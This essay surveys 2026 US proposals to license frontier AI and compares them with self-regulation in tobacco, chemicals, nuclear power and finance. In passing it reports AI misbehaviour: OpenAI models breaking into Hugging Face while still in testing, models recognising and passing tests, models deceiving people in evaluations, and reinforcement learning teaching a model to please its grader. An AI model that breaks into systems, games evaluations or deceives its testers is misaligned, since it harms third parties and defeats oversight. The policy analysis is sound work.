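Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte. The original bill contains an unusually explicit standard. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. Drug reviewers strike the same balance, but here it is applied to a product with millions of uses. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to the public and could cause a $5 trillion disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected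 loss is $25 billion and the model fails, but no test available today can distinguish between those two probabilities.

Under the July bill, private verifiers propose their own benchmarks and procedures, and an official licenses the verifiers whose proposals seem adequate. A verifier can lose its licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

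The bill's threshold is easier to apply. It counts later training as well as the original run, so a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has a frontier model. Its fault is that the regulator may raise it but not lower it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer can reach the same ability with an eighth of the operations and fall outside the law.

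### A permit for "advanced" AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would in effect create a permit system. The department's secretary would decide what counts as "advanced", could change the threshold as the technology improved, and would have complete access to the companies' computers and buildings. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties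 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

The scope of the bill's permanent ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Under the sponsors' summary, the term covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second description fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a ban. The first is far broader, and a lawyer could argue that it already covers chatbots that translate, write programs and pass professional exams better than most people. If a court agreed, the ban would apply to products that many people use every day, and the government would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors presumably don't intend this, since their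 pause would be pointless if the ban already covered today's best models.

Several AI company employees have endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games.

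None of the four bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, when they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto whatever it passes.

### What the White House already demands

The Trump administration has been acting without a statute. Its SI Force, a White House body on frontier AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. American companies may therefore already face something close to licensing.

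An informal system can start quickly, which matters because SAFE's main measures would not take effect for 18 months. But a company that disagrees with the White House has no published standard to cite, no deadline for a decision and no obvious appeal. The old encryption rules ran into trouble in court partly because they lacked these safeguards. The public has little protection either, because a later administration could drop the demands as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

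### Licensing without an agreed standard

Critics of licensing ask what a regulator would check. A bridge inspector knows what load a bridge must carry, but engineers have not agreed on how to show that a frontier model is safe. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises this problem with proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. He asks whether the rule would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to tidy up training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that, without a definition, anyone could tell what the ban prohibited.

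A licensing system can begin before the science behind it is settled, as the American one for drugs did in 1938. But a simple animal test would have caught the poison that prompted that law. A model that recognises when it is being tested is harder to assess, and a licence based on a test the model has learned to pass could be worse than no licence, because customers would trust it.

Regulators could start with the facilities where companies train and test models, where good practice is better understood. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, finds security rules for these facilities the least controversial of the proposals. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access during training, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to attack its own defences. Inspectors can check physical measures, such as whether a cable is connected, more easily than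 they can check whether a model is honest. Regulating these facilities would resemble registering laboratories that hold dangerous microbes.

### The nuclear regulator's record

Opponents of AI licensing often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975. No American reactor whose first application went to the NRC began commercial operation until 2023. The small-reactor company NuScale spent about $500 million preparing its design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Critics conclude that a regulator blamed for accidents, but not for the coal that people burn instead, will always ask for more studies.

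The commission's defenders point to other causes. American power companies cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. NuScale's first customers withdrew in November 2023, after the company had won approval, because the expected price of the power had risen sharply. Licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took from 2008 to 2012, but construction lasted until 2023 and 2024, and the cost more than doubled.

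Both sides are partly right. Licensing caused less than half of the delay at Vogtle, but four years is still a long time, and the regulator also sets the design rules that add to construction costs. Congress apparently accepted some of the criticism, because in 2024 it told the commission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In 2025 Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

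Even an 18-month review would be too slow for AI. If a company finishes a new model every four months, it will have finished four more before the regulator rules on the first. Under SAFE, evaluators would work inside the company so that much of the review takes place while the model is still in training. Legislators could also set a short deadline after which a model is approved automatically unless the regulator objects, but a rule of that kind nearly let thalidomide onto the American market.

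### Who can afford a licence

Licensing can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $100 million. OpenAI's requests to Congress in September included independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and constant monitoring, all of which a large company can afford.

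The July version of FRONTIER exempts small developers. A company becomes a "large frontier developer" only if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Assessment by independent verifiers starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would escape even the lowest tier. Investors have already put billions into companies of roughly this kind, which plan to build superintelligence before they sell anything.

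The big companies also disagree about which rules they want. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and that leaked in October. He considers it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If he is right, an established company can gain from a weak federal law as well as a strict one, because a weak law may prevent stronger rules later.

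### Models that nobody releases

Drug law applies at the point of sale because a medicine does no harm in a warehouse. A frontier model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did in July. MONITOR's approval requirement applies at release, so it would not have covered that incident. The EU's law mostly applies when a developer puts a model on the market, so it also largely fails to cover models that stay inside a company.

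A month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The bill's July text required developers to explain in their safety plans how they decide whether to use a model internally, but left that decision to them. SAFE would require government evaluators to test a model before the developer's own staff could use it.

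Nobody can evaluate a model without running it, so a workable rule would probably allow early internal tests only under strict isolation and require approval before the company gave the model internet access or let it help build its successor. Some campaigners would instead require companies to release a model publicly three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because public use may not show what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The requirement would also expose the public to the model first, although it is meant to protect them.

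### Foreign developers

An American licensing requirement does not bind a laboratory in China. If the American review takes six months and a Chinese company is three months behind, the Chinese model comes out first. If anyone can download it, American customers can have it within minutes. Licensing of encryption exports failed in much the same way.

Supporters of licensing have a partial answer to the objection about foreign competition. A country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does, and most foreign developers want American or European customers. This works for a company that runs its model on its own servers and charges for access, but not for a model that people can download from the internet, so Sanders and Casar also want export controls and international agreements. Foreign competition is a weaker objection to rules on training sites, because if an American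 company's models accidentally attack American hospitals, the hospitals are no better off if a Chinese company is equally careless.

### The light-touch alternative

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, opposes heavy regulation of AI. Writing for Cato, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want strict rules, but any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a modest law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

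Lorica proposes a light-touch approach that applies existing laws to AI in each industry. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans already has to obey lending law, and a hospital is already responsible for its diagnoses. This approach avoids almost every objection to licensing, because the standards exist, the regulators know their industries, and nobody has to define superintelligence. But it leaves a gap where no industry's laws apply. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, for example, they weren't lending money or treating patients, and the existing law on breaking into computers mainly covers people who do it on purpose. Lorica would also add duties to monitor agents, report serious incidents inside laboratories and give independent evaluators proper access to unreleased models, which is already more than federal law requires.

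### What each mistake would cost

A government can misclassify frontier AI by treating a useful tool with manageable dangers as intrinsically harmful, or by treating an intrinsically harmful product as a tool.

If frontier AI is mostly a tool, a ban gives up its benefits for very little in return. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would give up the faster medical discoveries, scientific research and lower costs that more capable AI could bring (ITIF, 2026). These are predictions from an organisation that generally favours new technology, but nuclear power shows that such losses can be real. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. Each reactor that excessive caution stopped would therefore probably have saved some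 lives, although nobody can identify whose.

Leaded petrol shows the opposite mistake. In 1924 several workers making the lead additive died of poisoning, and its manufacturer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies handled the additive carefully. The committee had treated the danger as one of workplace accidents, but the greater harm came from the exhaust of cars running properly. It advised further study as more people drove, but for decades the industry produced most of the research. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or roughly 2.6 each, because of childhood exposure to lead, mainly from petrol.

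A regulator can err by banning a kind of AI that was safe enough, which loses a benefit *B*, or by allowing a kind that was not, which causes harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the AI is the dangerous kind, a ban is the better choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). If a one-year ban would cost $1 trillion and the harm would be $9 trillion, the ban is worth it when *p* is above 10%. If the harm would be $99 trillion, the threshold falls to 1%. But if the ban had to last ten years to prevent the $9 trillion harm, it would cost $10 trillion, and *p* would have to be above about 53%.

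Licensing changes the calculation because it gives up only part of the benefit. If it costs $100 billion in delay and prevents half of the $9 trillion harm, it pays for itself when *p* is above about 2%, well below the threshold for the one-year ban. If the tests caught only one dangerous model in twenty, *p* would have to be above roughly 20%, and the ban would pay for itself at a lower probability than the licence. The quality of the tests therefore matters at least as much as the choice of category.

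The formula can't settle the argument, because people who have studied the question disagree about *p* by far more than the difference between 2% and 20%. It also assumes that a government can correct its mistake when it learns more. Legislators can repeal a ban, though strict categories tend to last, as researchers who want to study Schedule I drugs have found. Correcting the opposite mistake, regulating too loosely, can be harder. Refiners could stop adding lead to petrol, but if a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no government can collect the copies.

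## When an industry can be trusted to regulate itself

AI companies know more about their models than any government inspector does, and they can change their own rules in a week. Governments have often accepted reasons like these for letting an industry write and enforce its own safety rules. According to a common argument, whether this can work depends on the kind of harm:

1. If ordinary use of a product does the harm, a company can reduce the harm only by selling less.
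2. A company will not keep to a rule that makes it sell less.
3. So an industry whose harm is intrinsic cannot regulate itself.
4. If the harm comes from defects, accidents or misuse, a company can reduce it without losing sales, and may even gain customers.
5. So an industry whose harm is incidental can regulate itself.

Suppose a cigarette company earns a dollar on each of the billion packets it sells a year. If it wants to kill a tenth fewer smokers and cannot make its cigarettes safer, it has to sell about 100 million fewer packets and give up $100 million. A saw maker, by contrast, could profit from adding a $5 guard, because customers may pay $8 more for a safer saw.

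But if a chemical company fits a filter that costs $5 a barrel, it mostly helps the people who live near its plant, and buyers won't pay extra for that. The pollution is incidental, since the company could make the same chemical without it, yet the company loses money on the filter. The fourth step therefore holds only if the people at risk are also the customers, or if a court or regulator makes the company pay for the harm.

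### Tobacco's promises

In December 1953, soon after researchers reported that tobacco tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products did not injure health, accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials.

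To keep their promise, the tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had recommended and then helped to run. The committee gave grants to real scientists, some of whom did respectable work. But little of that work tested whether smoking causes disease, and the companies cited the programme as proof that the question was still open. The committee, later renamed, operated until the 1998 settlement closed it. Taken literally, the pledge would have required the companies to stop selling cigarettes at some point in those 44 years.

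The industry also adopted an advertising code in 1964. The code banned advertisements aimed at the young and let an administrator fine offenders up to $100,000, though he apparently never did. This record fits the second step of the argument well.

The members of the global tobacco treaty have concluded that the tobacco industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the members adopted guidelines for applying it, and the first principle is that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should deal with the industry "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it (quoted in TobaccoIntelligence). They should also hold any meetings in the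 open, refuse partnerships, and never accept a voluntary code in place of a law. A minister can still ask a cigarette company for its sales figures, but should not invite it to help draft a packaging law.

### If the company can change its product

Clive Bates, who used to run the anti-smoking charity ASH, argues in *The Irreconcilable Conflict Principle (redux)* that the principle is a mistake. He accepts Article 5.3 itself, which he reads as ordinary good practice against capture by business. He objects to the principle, which was added in 2008, because it is a factual claim that no later evidence can overturn. Under the principle, whatever helps a tobacco company must hurt public health, so a safer product that the company wants to sell must be bad too.

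His main counterexample is Sweden, where few people smoke and many use snus, a moist tobacco tucked under the lip. In a sequel, *How to eliminate the tobacco industry*, Bates puts Swedish smoking below 5%, compared with 24% across Europe. He adds that Philip Morris International now gets about 42% of its revenue from smoke-free products and aims for two-thirds by 2030, while British American Tobacco gets about 18% and aims for half by 2035. Investors pay about $22 for each dollar of Philip Morris's yearly profit and about $13 for each dollar of British American Tobacco's. Some analysts attribute the difference to the smoke-free products. If they are right, a tobacco company can make its shareholders richer by moving its customers off cigarettes.

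Bates is right that the first step holds for a product but not always for the company that sells it. A company with a safer way to satisfy the same customers can do less harm without selling less. But Philip Morris still gets more than half its revenue from the older products, and it may profit most by selling pouches where people have given up smoking and cigarettes where they haven't. Any seller of nicotine also gains when a teenager who didn't use nicotine becomes addicted. Bates wants governments to align the companies' incentives with health "by force of law as necessary", so he is not proposing self-regulation.

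He also warns that strict rules can protect the companies they target. By his count, large tobacco companies hold 82 of the 89 American authorisations for smoke-free products, although thousands of smaller firms applied.

### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry is a good test of the fourth step, because a plant can usually emit less poison and still make the same product. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which all members had to join. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices. One required each company to work continually to reduce its waste, but the company chose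 its own target and assessed itself each year, with its chief executive signing the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that a company must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so one pound of the most toxic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally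 emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that stayed out, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but this method can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left after the start. They are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Companies could reduce their emissions, since the industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in the same decade.

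The firms that joined may have been the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, in which case they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. A later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), accounted for this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, pressure from New Jersey officials might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme though nothing else had changed in Louisiana. The study found that membership did not reduce pollution on average across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the test, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, which would cancel more than a year of the usual improvement.

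Both studies measure routine emissions, and Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents, which are too rare to compare in this way. The studies also cover the years before the association began to require outside certification in 2002. Still, two large studies with different methods found no benefit in an industry whose harm is incidental, so the fifth step can't be right as it stands.

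Responsible Care did help protect its members' share prices. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in related businesses. Afterwards these losses were much smaller, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, which describes King's later research. This could happen because, as King and Lenox had suggested, pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through the industry's reputation, unlike overfishing, which hurts every fisherman directly. A trade association can repair that reputation without reducing the pollution.

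### The nuclear operators' institute

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 gave American nuclear companies a similar scare, and before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, some on loan from other power companies, visit each plant, grade it and recommend changes, and the heads of the companies hear how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his standard study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after the operators' discovery that one company's accident could ruin them all.

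INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it also has leverage that Responsible Care lacked. The industry's mutual insurer covers only companies that belong to INPO, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up both INPO and the insurer with its power to close a plant. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), drawing on Rees, describes how INPO forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC.

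The results look good. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have managed around 90% in most years since 2000. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which used to happen several times a year at each reactor, have become rare. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and companies that had to sell power in competitive markets had their own reasons to keep reactors running. Both bodies also failed to notice in time that acid was eating into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water.

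King and Lenox attribute the contrast with Responsible Care partly to nuclear power having fewer companies and partly to weak competition, since governments set the price of electricity. They also quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) likewise attributes the contrast to INPO's agreement with a regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

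Shared damage was not enough by itself to make reactor owners police one another. Trout points out that they have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, yet they did not start until Three Mile Island. Shared damage can also encourage secrecy. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both began to come out, and other power companies pressed them to settle. INPO's reports are secret too. The NRC can read them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let it withhold them from the public, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop supplying such information.

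| Scheme | Harm | Power to punish | Regulator behind it | Does one member's failure hurt the rest? | Can outsiders see failures? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research committee, 1954–1998 | Intrinsic | None | None | Hardly | Only through death statistics | Helped the companies deceive the public |
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | Incidental | Expulsion, never used | None with a role in it | Yes, through reputation | Partly, through emissions reports | No measured cut in members' pollution |
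| INPO | Incidental | Peers, insurance, reports to the NRC | Yes | Yes, through reputation and shared payments | The NRC can; the public mostly can't | Much more reliable plants |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | In dispute | None | Partly, in the EU and California | Probably | Mostly what the companies disclose | Mixed |

The type of harm still matters, because no penalty short of closing the business would have made cigarettes safe. For incidental harm, whether self-regulation works seems to depend on whether somebody outside the industry can find out about a bad member and act against it. The biologists at Asilomar managed with little such oversight, but they were not selling anything, and the agency that funded their research could withdraw the money.

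Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They draw eight lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, and argue that industry bodies can use the companies' expertise without overburdening them. Both industries show that voluntary work can save lives, but they are favourable cases for self-regulation. An airline can't hide a crash, crashes frighten passengers away from other airlines too, and the government can ground a fleet.

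### Companies that advertise the danger

Unlike the leaders of the tobacco companies in 1954, the leaders of AI developers say in public that their product might kill everyone. Kayser-Bril, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, regards this as a strategy and notes that even the nuclear industry always played its risks down. Early in 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other harms AI was already doing, and rules on those would have cost the companies money. Talk of extinction made such harms look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium in March observed one.

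His theory explains why the warnings so often concern future models rather than the faults of present ones. It does not explain why OpenAI would publish an account of its own models breaking into another company, or why its rivals publish tests in which their models deceive people. Such admissions help the people suing these companies and give regulators reasons to act. Other observers see candour, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it is more useful to look at what a company does when taking its own warning seriously would be against its interests.

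AI companies have a poor record of regulating themselves. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee covering its new models. The company said that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already cut the time it spent on testing before release. Another two months of testing delays a model's release by two months, and customers may have gone elsewhere by then. So even if the harm from AI is incidental, a company can lose business by making its product safer.

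Trout separates two kinds of safety. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so competition already pushes it to try. A company that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 gains almost nothing that customers would notice, and other developers share the benefit to the industry's reputation without paying for it. Preventing invented facts is like putting a guard on a saw, while reducing the risk of catastrophe is like installing the filter at the chemical plant. Trout also worries about well-meaning developers. If ten companies each judge honestly whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one can release it even if the other nine think it is unsafe.

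Voluntary promises can still be useful as drafts of laws. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that trying out a practice shows legislators whether it works, as airlines' own standards did before the government adopted many of them. California's law on frontier models follows this pattern by requiring large developers to publish and obey the kind of safety plan that several had written voluntarily. The tobacco companies, by contrast, made promises so that a law would look unnecessary.

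### Letting outsiders look

INPO works partly because someone other than the plant's owner sees the evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic has given it unusual access, and the results have been both encouraging and worrying.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators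 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's wording is more honest, because the 1.5% gap between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concludes that those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

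METR, an outside reviewer, had publicly contradicted Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and nothing comparable happened at the tobacco research committee. But Anthropic decided what everyone else could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it and have to trust METR on a question that METR's own staff found uncertain.

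The terms also depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. INPO's inspectors also keep information confidential, but the NRC can read their reports and act on them. METR can publish its findings but has to hope that somebody acts on them. The White House's demand for external auditors might strengthen METR's position if the auditors can report to officials with the power to stop a model.

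Employees are the other main source of information, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn when a company and its employees disagree. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

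The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answers that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a real rule about secrets and enforce it against people whose message it dislikes. Nobody outside the company has seen enough to judge, and no independent body is responsible for finding out. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI researcher who now wants to tell an evaluator something awkward will probably think about the dismissals first.

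### Agreeing on limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

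The companies would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Under such a limit, a company could not go below a set perplexity until it had shown that its next model would be safe.

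Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models that way. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that this kind of training can also teach a model to please its grader.

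Kaplan criticizes how the limit would be measured, and the exchange shows that two rivals can at least discuss a limit in public. A limit would remove Anthropic's excuse for dropping its guarantee, because every company would slow down together. But the proposal has no penalty for a company that cheats and no regulator to catch it, which leaves it closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It may also be illegal, because American antitrust law can treat competitors that agree to hold back a better product as a cartel. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists penalties first among the conditions for an effective scheme, and adds that an industry body that imposes them may break antitrust law.

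### A supervised industry regulator

Thomas proposes solving both problems with a model from finance. Anyone who wants to run a brokerage in the United States has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine brokers or bar them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve major new rules, usually within a few months. Minor rules take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Brokers can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a court.

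For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas would build that body from the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that he says includes every major American developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. If a model scored above an agreed danger level on a test of biological knowledge, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

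This plan supplies the penalties and the regulator that Responsible Care lacked. It also addresses the complaint that safe companies lose to careless ones, because every company must follow the same rules. It could keep up with the technology better than Congress can, since a new test could take effect the day the body published it.

Financial self-regulation has also failed at times, as Thomas acknowledges. In 1994 two economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. If a gap of 12.5 cents would have been enough, an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid at least $125 too much. The dealers' own regulator had let this continue, and the SEC later required it to have more directors from outside the industry. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq,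 ran an enormous fraud for years, and neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped him.

Thomas expects misconduct to be harder to hide in AI, because the self-regulatory body would have perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands. That is true, but a dozen very rich companies can also agree among themselves more easily, and an agency that depends on them for information may not notice. A broker's fraud can be traced through trading records and victims' missing money, but a model's hidden tendency to deceive its testers leaves no such evidence until it causes harm. INPO's success depended on an NRC with its own engineers and the power to close a plant, so the agency supervising AI would need staff who can test models themselves.

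Courts may also delay the penalties. Under the US Constitution, a private body can exercise government power only if a government agency has the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A few weeks' delay seldom matters much with a broker, but it might matter with an AI model that has started attacking other people's computers.

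Trout would prefer that the government require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a mutual insurer that they own together, as nuclear companies do. Each developer would pay a premium in advance, based on how safe it was, and vote on the standards for the others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes a similar case from nuclear history, and adds that self-regulation lasts only if the threat of government action remains. The main limit is money, since Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Thomas objects that nuclear insurance did not prevent Three Mile Island, and that it works today alongside a strong regulator. Trout partly agrees, but notes that the reactors at Three Mile Island had liability insurance from an ordinary company at the time, which he takes as a sign that a mutual insurer works better.

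### The objection to antitrust exemptions

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks AI companies should get no special legal regime. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she notes that they have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and a federal law that overrides state laws. She sees all three requests as attempts to escape the laws that apply to everyone else. She compares them to the broad immunity that Congress gave internet companies in the 1990s, which protected those companies from ordinary negligence claims for decades.

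She argues that existing law deters dangerous products. A company that expects to pay for a disaster will avoid causing one, and investors will not fund a company that admits its product may destroy civilisation. Companies can share safety information without colluding. If they could collude, they would form a cartel with enough political power to weaken the liability that now restrains them. Lobbyists would also find it much easier to capture a single federal regulator than fifty state attorneys general and thousands of private lawyers.

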